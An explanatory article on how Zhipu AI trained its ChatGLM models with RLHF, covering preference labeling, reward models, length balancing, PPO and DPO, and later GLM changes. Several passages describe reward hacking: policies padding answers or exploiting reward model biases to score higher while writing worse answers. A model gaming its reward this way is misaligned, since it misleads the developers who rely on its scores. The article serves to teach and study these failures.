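# ChatGLM-RLHF: how Zhipu AI trained ChatGLM on human preferences

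## What ChatGLM-RLHF is and how training on human preferences works

ChatGLM-RLHF is the procedure that the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used to train their ChatGLM chat models on human judgments. A team of eleven led by Zhenyu Hou described it in an April 2024 paper. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Hou and colleagues applied the method to models with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), from the family behind the public chat service chatglm.cn. When human judges compared the larger model before and after this training, the later version won 15 percentage points more of the comparisons than it lost.

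The method was already standard by then. OpenAI had used it to make ChatGPT, and other large developers had adopted it. The paper is interesting for its practical detail. It describes what went wrong when one company applied the method to large models for a product with real users, and how its engineers dealt with those problems.

### Zhipu AI and the GLM models

Tang Jie, who co-wrote the paper, and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua. Its models are named after GLM (General Language Model), a training method presented in 2022, and the chat versions were called ChatGLM. The company has used the name Z.ai outside China since July 2025. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese developer of language models to go public, and by August its market value was about US$62 billion. It then raised around US$5 billion more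 for its next models, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

Zhipu's models have changed a great deal since the paper. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. GLM-5.3 followed in August with the same 743-billion-parameter base, and Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is everything developers do to a model after its first, largest round of learning from text. The gains Z.ai listed were in coding, long tasks and finding software vulnerabilities, rather than in making a chatbot's answers more agreeable.

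Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers on 23 November 2026, with image input and a context window of one million tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is the company's first "Loop Transformer", a network that passes its data through the same group of layers several times. Z.ai plans to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening", as quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). Developers got API access on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The ChatGLM models of 2024 are therefore several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

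### From raw text to a preferred answer

One of the example prompts in the paper is about a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget. It is a useful example to follow through the whole process because some answers are plainly better than others, though there is no single right one. The itineraries and scores below are made up.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developers have a network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal about the world, including where the Forbidden City is and roughly what a hostel bed costs. But it has learned to continue text, and an answer is only one way to continue from a question. Given the Beijing request, a pretrained model might produce a second traveller's question, because on many web pages one question follows another.

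Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the pretrained model to answer requests. Annotators write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developers train the model to predict those answers token by token. After this training, the model responds to a request for an itinerary by writing one. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for RLHF and the baseline for measuring its gains.

This kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the annotator by making the annotator's exact words more probable. If the annotator started the trip at the Temple of Heaven, an equally good plan that starts at the Summer Palace departs from the target, and so does a plan with an invented train fare. The training signal doesn't directly mark the plan with the invented fare as worse. The model also never sees a bad answer labeled as bad.

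Preference pairs supply that information. Suppose the SFT model writes two itineraries for the same request. The first is lively and detailed but exceeds the traveller's budget, while the second is plainer but stays within it. An annotator marks the second as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one preference pair.

People cannot label every answer a model will write, so the developers train a reward model on the pairs people have already labeled. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer altered to return a single number instead of predicting a token. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. Once trained, the reward model can score a single answer to a prompt, giving, say, 1.4 to the plain itinerary and 0.6 to the expensive one. Only the differences between scores reflect what people preferred,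 since adding ten to every score would leave each comparison unchanged.

The last stage trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the chat model the policy at this stage, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. Hou and colleagues mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that works in short rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The next round uses the updated weights.

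To judge whether an answer is high-scoring, PPO compares its reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic, which is trained alongside the policy. If the critic predicts 1.0 for the Beijing request and the new itinerary scores 1.5, the answer did better than expected, so PPO raises the probability of its tokens. If the itinerary scored 0.7 instead, PPO would lower their probability. PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from changing a lot in a single update, because one batch of answers is a small, noisy sample.

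No person reads the itineraries that the policy writes during this stage. This makes the method affordable, because a fixed set of human labels can guide the model through far more new answers. But the policy also learns from whatever the reward model measures, including its mistakes.

### Why people compare answers, and why the score needs a penalty

To write an excellent three-day itinerary, an annotator has to know the city, check opening days and prices, and fit the journeys together. Choosing between two finished itineraries is much easier, because the annotator can see that one breaks the budget without being able to write a better one. Comparison therefore lets people teach a model to do things somewhat better than they could themselves. Fine-tuning on written answers offers little of this benefit, because it trains the model to match what the annotators wrote.

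Comparisons are also more consistent than scores. When annotators rate itineraries from 1 to 10, one may give most of them a 7 and another a 5, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. Two annotators who score differently can still agree about which of two answers is better.

The advantage shrinks when quality is hard to judge. For example, the Palace Museum in the Forbidden City normally closes on Mondays, and an annotator who does not know this may prefer a well-presented travel plan that includes a Monday visit. Long mathematical proofs are harder still to judge, because finding a wrong step can take nearly as much skill as writing the proof. In such cases, the labels record which answer looked better to someone with limited time, and the reward model learns from them without any way to check whether they are right.

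This matters more because RLHF trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, rather than only using the reward model to rank existing answers. Suppose annotators often preferred longer itineraries because they happened to contain more useful facts. The reward model may come to score length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by adding a paragraph of good wishes to each day of the plan. The further this goes, the less reliable the scores become, because the reward model learned from human comparisons of answers that weren't padded this way.

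The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that the policy tries to increase is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers that the policy itself writes, the expression in brackets is the KL divergence.

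The bracket is a sum over tokens. If the SFT model gave the word "hostel" a probability of 0.3 in the itinerary and the policy gives it 0.6, that token adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Over a whole answer, the bracket might be 4 for a sensible itinerary that scores 1.5. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 and the policy receives 1.3. A padded itinerary might get an undeservedly high score of 2.0 from the reward model, but its bracket is 30 because the SFT model would almost never have written it. The penalty is then 1.5, so the policy receives 0.5, less than it does for the sensible itinerary.

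Setting β is a compromise. If β is zero, nothing keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model scores most reliably. If it is very high, the policy stays so close to the SFT model that the human labels hardly change it. At any setting, the penalty measures how far the model has moved, not whether the move did harm. A friendlier tone throughout a long answer may add a lot to the penalty, while a single missing bracket in structured data may add almost nothing, even though it makes the whole answer useless to the program that reads it.

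### What the authors set out to add

Hou and colleagues said they published ChatGLM-RLHF because most public work on RLHF used small models, trained only part of the model's weights, or measured success on academic benchmarks. A company with a live service needs to train all the weights of a large model and handle whatever its users type.

Memory requirements explain much of that gap. PPO normally keeps four networks running: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a fixed copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty. The first two are being trained, which takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter with common methods. That comes to about 96 gigabytes for a 6-billion-parameter model and 512 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter one, before counting the other three networks. A leading AI chip of the time held 80 gigabytes. Partial fine-tuning avoids most of this memory use by leaving nearly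 all the weights unchanged, but a team that works this way may never encounter the instabilities that appear when every weight is trained.

Another problem is that benchmarks hide rare failures. They report averages over a fixed set of questions, and an average barely changes if a model starts to fail on one request in a hundred. But for a customer whose software depends on that request, the product has stopped working. The odd cases that ChatGLM-RLHF refers to are failures of this kind, such as failing to produce valid JSON, a common format for structured data.

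The gap was real, although narrower than it may sound. Meta had already published a long account of RLHF on its Llama 2 models in 2023, at up to 70 billion parameters, and Hou and colleagues used its reward models as a point of comparison for their own. Their contribution is best read as a second detailed record from inside a company, this time from a Chinese-language service. They drew four main lessons from it:

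- Annotators need explicit criteria for what makes one answer better than another, or their labels will be too inconsistent to learn from.
- A reward model picks up accidental signs of quality, answer length above all, and developers should remove that bias before they train a policy against it.
- Scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, and subtracting a baseline reward makes large-scale training steadier.
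- RLHF can erode abilities that the SFT model had, and mixing some supervised examples into the training helps to preserve them.

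## Collecting preferences and training the reward model

### Which prompts to keep

A poor prompt can spoil a comparison between responses. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, chose prompts to match what real applications need. They drew up a taxonomy of prompt intentions and made sure every category had enough examples. A classifier then scored each prompt on clarity of intention, clarity of meaning, and whether a model could answer it.

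The request for a three-day Beijing itinerary passed. "The gentleman attended the meeting, dressed in formal attire" did not, because nobody can tell whether the user wants a translation, a correction or a story. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" doesn't make sense as a request, and no model can know tomorrow's winning lottery number. Simple rules also removed prompts that were too short. (A later filter, applied before PPO, used the reward model's own scores.)

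Unclear prompts make preference labels less informative. If one annotator takes the sentence about the gentleman as a translation exercise and another as the start of a story, they will prefer different answers for reasons that have little to do with quality. But real users do send vague and unanswerable requests, and the right response is often to ask what they mean or to admit ignorance. If the filter works perfectly, the data contain no pair in which "I can't know that" is preferred to an invented lottery number, so the model has to learn this at some other stage. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this drawback, nor do they report how many prompts they discarded or how often the classifier was right.

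### What the annotators judged

For each remaining prompt, an annotator saw two answers and chose the better one based on helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer met every requirement of the prompt with accurate, useful and logically consistent information. Helpfulness also included fluency, so grammatical errors and unexpected switches between Chinese and English counted against an answer. Safety meant avoiding content that was harmful, toxic or might provoke controversy.

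The annotators weighed all this themselves and gave one overall preference, the only label the reward model learned from. This keeps the labeling simple but leaves the reasons for each choice unrecorded. Suppose one answer about a disputed historical event is informative and the other avoids the subject. An annotator who applies the controversy criterion strictly will choose the evasive answer, and the label won't show that the choice was based on safety. With enough labels like this, the reward model could learn to score evasive answers highly in general. Hou and colleagues give no examples of controversial content and no rule for cases where the two criteria conflict.

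In *Llama 2* (2023), Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta instead trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The two goals sometimes conflict, so a single model trained on both kinds of judgment has to compromise. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the answer people preferred 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the safety model.

After annotation, the Zhipu team removed ties and cycles. A cycle occurs when people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can satisfy all three labels, since A would have to score higher than itself.

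Zhipu AI trained the reward model on 221,866 comparisons. The average conversation had 2.4 turns, with 314 tokens of earlier dialogue, 104 in the prompt and 268 in each answer. For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, more than six times as many.

The paper is inconsistent about where the answers came from. In the introduction, annotators choose between two outputs of the SFT model, but the data collection section mentions "various chat models" and sampling strategies. Both could be true if the team used several versions of its own model. The source matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Answers from the SFT model resemble what the policy writes early in PPO, while a wider mixture prepares the reward model for more styles but uses some labels on answers the policy would never write. Touvron and colleagues dealt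 with this by collecting new comparisons from each successive version of their chat model.

### From choices to scores

Hou and colleagues started the reward model from the weights of the SFT model and trained it to minimise this loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred and y₂ the one they rejected. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that y₁ is preferred, an idea from the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31.

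The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same loss as 0.5 and −0.5, about 0.31. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ for every prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Answers to the Beijing request could all score around 5 and answers to a mathematics question around −3 without increasing the loss.

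During training, the Zhipu team saw the distribution of scores swing widely. To steady it, they added a second term to the loss, the sum of the two squared scores:

r(x, y₁)² + r(x, y₂)²

For the scores 5 and 4 this penalty is 41, and for 0.5 and −0.5 it is 0.5. The second pair now gives a lower total loss, so the scores settle around zero during training.

The penalty also shrinks the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, because a large gap needs at least one score far from zero. The size of this effect depends on the penalty's weight, which ChatGLM-RLHF doesn't report. With a weight of 1, the gap that minimizes the loss for a pair would be about 0.4 points, even if every annotator agreed on the winner. With a weight of 0.01, it would be about 3.4. The weight also affects PPO, because smaller gaps in reward count for less against the same KL penalty.

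Centring the scores does not make them comparable across prompts, because the penalty pulls the scores of two excellent answers to one prompt towards the same values as those of two terrible answers to another. Hou and colleagues still found large differences in scores between tasks, which they dealt with during PPO.

### Balancing answer lengths

Before training, the team used a method they called Bucket-Based Length Balancing to keep the reward model from scoring length in place of content. For each pair, they calculated the difference in token count between the two answers, and they grouped pairs with similar differences into buckets. Within each bucket, they evened out the number of pairs won by the longer answer and the number won by the shorter one.

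Suppose the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 pairs in a hypothetical bucket where the answers differ by 50 to 60 tokens. A scorer that always picks the longer answer gets 70% of these pairs right. If the team discards 400 of the 700 at random, the longer answer wins 300 of the remaining 600 pairs, and the same scorer gets 50%, no better than chance. To do better, the reward model has to learn some other difference between the answers.

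In this example, balancing discards 40% of the bucket. Repeating the 300 rarer pairs or giving them more weight would keep all the data, but each of those labels, including any wrong ones, would count more than twice as much. Hou and colleagues don't say which method they used, how wide their buckets were, or whether the 221,866 comparisons are the total before or after balancing.

ChatGLM-RLHF says that finer buckets reduce the bias more. In a bucket covering differences from 0 to 100 tokens, longer and shorter answers can win equally often, yet the length differences can be larger when the longer answer wins. For example, the longer answers that won might be about 90 tokens longer, and those that lost only about 10 tokens longer. A scorer that adds 0.01 points per token would then favor the winner by about 0.9 points in the first group and the loser by about 0.1 points in the second. Its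 average loss would be 0.54, against 0.69 for a scorer that ignores length, so training would still reward length. Finer buckets prevent this, but each holds fewer pairs. If a bucket has six pairs and the longer answer won all six, discarding the surplus wins leaves no pairs.

The paper doesn't compare reward models trained with and without balancing, but other researchers have tested very similar methods. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which the Zhipu team cites, Prasann Singhal and colleagues balanced their data in bins of 10 tokens by discarding surplus pairs. Bu, Huo and colleagues tried the same approach on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025).

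| Study | Comparison data | Accuracy without and with balancing | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Long Way to Go* | WebGPT (open questions) | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | Stack (technical questions) | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | RLCD (machine-generated pairs) | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Bu and colleagues | WebGPT (open questions) | 62.2% → 59.1% | 0.51 → −0.11 |

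Balancing nearly always removed the link with length, though on RLCD the link barely weakened. Accuracy fell every time. Some of that drop is harmless, because longer answers are still preferred more often in the test pairs and the model has lost the shortcut of choosing by length.

The breakdown by Bu and colleagues is more worrying. Balancing cut the reward model's error rate from 64% to 37% where people had preferred the shorter answer, but raised it from 19% to 44% where they had preferred the longer one. People sometimes prefer longer answers because they contain more of what the user asked for, and the balanced model was worse at detecting this.

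Balancing also hurt the chat model. With a balanced reward model, PPO produced answers averaging 125 tokens, against 261 without balancing and 198 for the SFT model. The policy trained with balancing lost 45% of its comparisons with the policy trained without it and won 25%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the true margin may be smaller. The result depends on the data. Singhal and colleagues found that on the Stack dataset, balancing gave shorter answers that won 57% of simulated comparisons against ordinary PPO.

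Bu and colleagues proposed a reward model that scores quality and length separately and sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt. On WebGPT, this raised accuracy slightly, to 63.2%, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model by 37% to 28%. With two other base models, their method was more accurate than balancing but slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model.

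Even a successful correction for length can introduce other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the penalty also made the model hedge less and express more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. This penalty was applied directly during training, so the result doesn't prove that balanced data would have the same effect. The risk is similar, though, because reward models have other biases that a policy can exploit once longer answers stop earning higher rewards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some state-of-the-art reward models now have the opposite bias and penalise verbosity.

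Balancing was a reasonable precaution for ChatGLM and probably weakened the length bias, but the 32B model's answers still grew longer under PPO. Without the missing comparison, it is impossible to tell whether balancing improved the reward model overall.

### What 65% accuracy means

The team tested the reward model on pairs of answers to tasks from the human evaluation. The pairs had carefully checked labels, and the team counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

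| Reward model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 64% | 59% |
| ChatGLM-32B | 68% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | not given | about 64% |

The Llama 2 figure comes from Meta's own test data, which included pairs where annotators rated one response "negligibly better" or were unsure. Zhipu had removed ties from its annotations. These differences make it hard to conclude, as Hou and colleagues do, that the two models are on a par.

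A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the mixture of easy and hard pairs. Touvron and colleagues reported helpfulness accuracy of 80.7% on pairs where annotators judged one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they judged the difference negligible. A model that averages near 65% can therefore still be fairly accurate on the pairs where a mistake would do the most harm. Hou and colleagues don't break down their results this way.

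A reward model this unreliable can still guide training because PPO learns from many scores, and random errors largely cancel out across them. Suppose 101 prompts each offer a choice between an itinerary that stays within the budget and one that exceeds it, and the reward model has an independent 65% chance of ranking each pair correctly. The affordable itineraries will win most of the 101 comparisons more than 99% of the time, so the policy can learn to prefer them even though individual scores are often wrong.

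Systematic errors don't cancel out. If the wrong 35% all score a padded answer above a better short one, every batch pushes the policy towards padding, and more training makes this worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for human labels. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label error, but the reward model is likely to learn a consistent bias. Two reward models with the same 65% accuracy could therefore train very different chat models.

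The effect of a reward model's error also depends on what the policy is likely to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a simplified setting with a single prompt. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces has little effect. A score that is too low for a mediocre but common answer can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer before it finds a better one. They then designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

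It is also unclear how much better than 65% a reward model could have been, because the paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed. Suppose each label matches the majority opinion with the same probability on every pair. If two annotators agree 60% of the time, a reward model that always sided with the majority would match a single annotator's label only 72% of the time. At 90% agreement, it would reach 95%. The 32B model is close to the first limit but far below the second. The careful checking of the test labels may have raised the limit, but by an unknown amount.

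Hou and colleagues took the small gain from 6B to 32B as a sign that larger reward models bring limited benefits. Two model sizes are weak evidence for that, particularly since noisy labels could produce the same pattern. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy was still improving with both model size and data.

### What Zhipu did later

Zhipu's later models still learn from human preferences, along with other kinds of feedback. *GLM-4.5* (August 2025) describes a general stage of reinforcement learning that combined rules, human feedback and AI feedback. To improve the model broadly, Zhipu used only about 5,000 prompts, spread over 7 main categories, 33 subcategories and 139 finer ones. Annotators compared answers on qualities such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness, and Zhipu trained a reward model on their choices. An AI judge scored answers separately, using different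 criteria depending on whether the prompt had an objectively correct answer.

Zhipu also began to treat rare faults separately. In 2024, annotators considered language mixing along with everything else when giving an overall preference. According to *GLM-4.5*, faults such as language mixing and excessive repetition often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so training on ordinary prompts rarely gives the model a chance to learn from them. The team therefore collected prompts especially likely to trigger these faults and penalised the model when it made them.

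By February 2026, when it published *GLM-5*, Zhipu was combining three kinds of reward because each had different strengths and weaknesses. Rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they only cover what a programmer can specify, such as a required format. Scalar reward models, the type used for ChatGLM, give steady signals and make training efficient, but they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score through superficial patterns without getting better at the task. Generative reward models are language models that can write out an assessment before giving a score. Zhipu considered them harder to exploit but less consistent from one judgment to the next.

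However, a reward model's written assessment can be flawed even when its choice is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found this in 20–30% of the correct choices made by generative reward models. With only two answers to choose from, a model can pick the right one by luck or for a trivial reason. Training it only on whether its choice was correct then rewards the bad reasoning too. Wang and colleagues got better results by also rewarding agreement with critiques written by people.

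Zhipu's *GLM-5* team also added expert human answers to this stage of training as examples of good style and quality, because it had found that training only on model-written answers tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

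## Optimising the chat model against the reward

### Discarding prompts that teach nothing

Before starting PPO, the ChatGLM team used the trained reward model to filter its prompts. For each prompt, the team sampled K answers, scored them, and dropped the prompt if the variance of the scores was below a threshold.

Suppose four answers to one request score 1.4, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3, a variance of 0.0025. Once the critic has learned to predict 1.35 for this prompt, the scores give PPO almost no basis for making any answer more or less probable, and the small differences between them are probably noise. If the answers score 1.6, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3, the variance is about 0.5 and the policy can learn to favour the higher-scoring answers.

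Variance may be low because the answers are equally good or because the reward model can't distinguish them. If it scores valid and broken JSON almost equally, the filter will tend to remove the prompts where the difference matters. A single margin for all tasks would also favour tasks whose scores spread widely.

*GLM-4.5* describes the same problem in mathematics and similar tasks, where an answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if not. Hard problems early in training produce only zeros, and easy ones later produce only ones. In both cases the batch gives "no useful gradient signal". Zhipu therefore used a two-stage curriculum. The first stage used problems of moderate difficulty. The second used only problems with verified answers that the model failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. On a smaller experimental model, scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising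 in the second stage, while a model that stayed on moderate problems levelled off. This curriculum goes further than the 2024 filter, which ran once before training and could not adjust as the policy improved.

There are also sensible criteria other than variance. At ByteDance, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, their reward model rated the policy's answer above a strong reference answer. The researchers read those answers and found that many were worse than the references and exploited the reward model. They then normalised the scores within each domain and kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. A variance filter wouldn't catch this problem, because rewards vary widely on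 a prompt where some answers exploit the reward model and others don't.

### Subtracting a reference response

The reward model's scores differ greatly between tasks, for reasons that go back to its training loss. To correct for this, the ChatGLM team generated one reference response per prompt before PPO began and subtracted its score from the score of each new answer. With the KL penalty unchanged, the reward became

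R(x, y) = [r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)] − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

where y_ref is the reference response. Take an invented example in which a story scores 3.2 and its reference 3.0, while a mathematics answer scores −0.5 and its reference −1.5. On raw scores the story looks far better, by 3.7 points. After the subtraction, the story gets 0.2 and the mathematics answer 1.0, which fits the fact that the mathematics answer is the one that improved most on what the model wrote before.

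The team argued that subtracting the reference's score suits a reward model trained on comparisons, since the policy only has to score higher than the reference, whatever the absolute score. But the subtraction doesn't change the ultimate goal of training, because the policy only selects among answers to the same prompt, and subtracting the same number from all their scores leaves their order unchanged.

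The same holds for the average update. In the basic policy gradient method on which PPO builds, each sampled answer contributes its reward times ∇log π(y | x), the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more probable. Subtracting a constant b from every reward for a prompt changes the average contribution by

b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

with the sum running over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total has no gradient and b drops out. (PPO's limits on each update make this only approximately true in practice.)

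Subtracting the reference's score reduces the noise in the updates without changing the average update. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write two stories, A scoring 3.2 and B scoring 2.8. With raw scores, sampling A pushes the policy towards A by 3.2, and sampling B pushes it towards B by 2.8. The average is a push of 0.2 towards A, but it takes many samples to detect because the individual pushes are large and opposed. If the reference scores 3.0, sampling A pushes the policy towards A by 0.2. Sampling B gives a reward of −0.2, which also pushes the policy towards A by 0.2.

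However, a single reference is a noisy baseline. Suppose the answers to a prompt have an average score m and a standard deviation s. The average squared reward is m² + s² without a reference, and 2s² with one drawn from the same distribution. The reference therefore helps when the average score is more than one standard deviation from zero. With s = 0.5, the reference reduces the average squared reward from 9.25 to 0.5 if m = 3, but increases it from 0.26 to 0.5 if m = 0.1. The reference also stays the same while the policy improves, so by the end of training most answers should score higher than the reference and the rewards are no longer centred on zero.

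PPO already has a critic to predict each prompt's expected reward, and a perfect critic would make the reference unnecessary. The reference most likely helps early in training, before the critic has learned how scores differ between prompts. The policy still writes much like the SFT model then, so the rewards start near zero and the critic has less to learn. The team found training stable enough to skip the usual normalisation of rewards and advantages (an advantage is how far an answer's reward exceeds the critic's prediction).

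### The one comparison with and without the reference

The ChatGLM team trained the 32B model with and without the reference, using the same settings. The reward improved similarly in both runs. With the reference, it started near zero, which the team said made training steadier. They reported the same effect in the training loss.

ChatGLM-RLHF reports that, "as expected", the KL divergence from the SFT model rose much less in the run *without* the reference. This is puzzling because, taken literally, it counts against the method: a similar gain in reward with less drift from the SFT model is normally the better result. The words "as expected" suggest that the team may have swapped the two runs in the sentence. The comparison also covers only training curves. Nobody compared the answers of the two finished models, so the evidence supports the claim that training starts more smoothly with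 the reference, but not that the resulting chatbot is better.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a later paper on training models for empathetic conversation, gives the idea some support. It compared rewards from one reward model with and without a reference answer. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it. The run without the reference used unscaled scores, so a difference in scale may explain some of the delay. The reference was also a high-quality answer rather than just an earlier output of the same model. The ByteDance results show that a policy can learn to score higher than a reference while writing worse answers.

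### Abilities lost during RLHF

The ChatGLM team noticed that after RLHF the model was worse at some things it could do before. When asked "who are you?", the SFT model called itself ChatGLM, but the RLHF model called itself "an AI assistant". The RLHF model also sometimes produced invalid JSON. The team called this capability forgetting and suggested that it happened because the RLHF prompts differed from the supervised data and because the reward model could not detect such fine details.

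Both explanations are plausible. Annotators comparing two good answers may not care whether the chatbot gives its name, so the reward model would learn little about it from their preferences. A missing bracket adds little to the KL penalty, which the team calculated on answers to the RLHF prompts. If few of those prompts ask for JSON, the policy can get worse at JSON without raising the penalty much.

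The remedy was to add a small amount of supervised training to every PPO step. The combined loss was

L = L_RL − λ · Σ log π(y | x)

where L_RL is the negative of the reward and the sum runs over prompts with human-written answers for particular tasks. Minimising the second term raises the probability of each token in those answers. A correct JSON example therefore trains the model on every bracket, which a single score for the whole answer can't do. The idea had precedents. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for example, added a pretraining loss to its PPO objective, following OpenAI's earlier work. The ChatGLM version was more targeted, with examples from the specific tasks that the team wanted to protect.

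That is also its weakness, because someone has to notice or foresee the loss of an ability before adding examples of it. The remedy makes sense, but ChatGLM-RLHF doesn't measure how well it worked. It reports no test of the model without the extra loss, and no rates of invalid JSON before and after the loss was added.

Forgetting remained a problem in Zhipu's later models. While developing GLM-4.5, the company tried reinforcement learning in stages, raising the limit on answer length towards 64,000 tokens. The early stages made its experimental model "unlearn" long answers, and the final stage did not fully restore that ability. Training at the full length from the start worked better. For calls to outside tools, where a misplaced character can break a program, *GLM-4.5* describes a strict rule in place of a learned score. In step-by-step training, the model earned a reward of 1 if the call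 had the correct format and matched the right answer in every field, and 0 otherwise.

By *GLM-5*, Zhipu was training models in succession for reasoning, for agent tasks (long jobs carried out with tools) and for general conversation, and each stage could erode what the last had taught. It therefore added a final stage of distillation, in which the finished models from earlier stages act as teachers. The new model writes an answer to a prompt from a teacher's own training set, and each token gets the advantage

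log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the new model gives it 0.3, the advantage is about 0.69 and training makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is about −0.69. The method serves the same purpose as the supervised loss of 2024 but covers more, because nobody has to write the answers and the teacher corrects mistakes the new model makes itself. However, the method can only restore what some earlier model could do.

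Zhipu has since dropped the KL penalty from its reasoning training, in GLM-5's case to speed up improvement. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that in the second stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model, even a small penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting point, and the model's AIME 2024 score stopped improving. AIME's mathematics problems have checkable answers, but moving far from the starting point is riskier when the reward is a learned estimate of human preferences.

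### DPO, the simpler route

The ChatGLM team also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but replaces each score with β times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability after supervised fine-tuning. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, so DPO can reduce its loss while making both answers less likely.

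The original form of DPO trains directly on human labels, without a reward model. The ChatGLM team kept the reward model and used it to select pairs of answers with different scores. They could then make as many training pairs as they liked without having annotators label each one, but the pairs reflected the reward model's mistakes, including any remaining bias toward long answers. Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, also starts from scored answers but fine-tunes the model only on the best of them, so the model isn't trained to avoid the worse ones.

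Both alternatives are easier to run than PPO because all the answers exist before training starts, but the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it begins to write as it changes. The team therefore expected PPO to give better results, and chose it for the human evaluation after it scored slightly higher than DPO in automatic tests.

### Why generation dominates the cost

Generating new answers took more than 80% of PPO's training time, so doubling the speed of generation would cut the total by more than 40%. Doubling the speed of everything else would save less than 10%.

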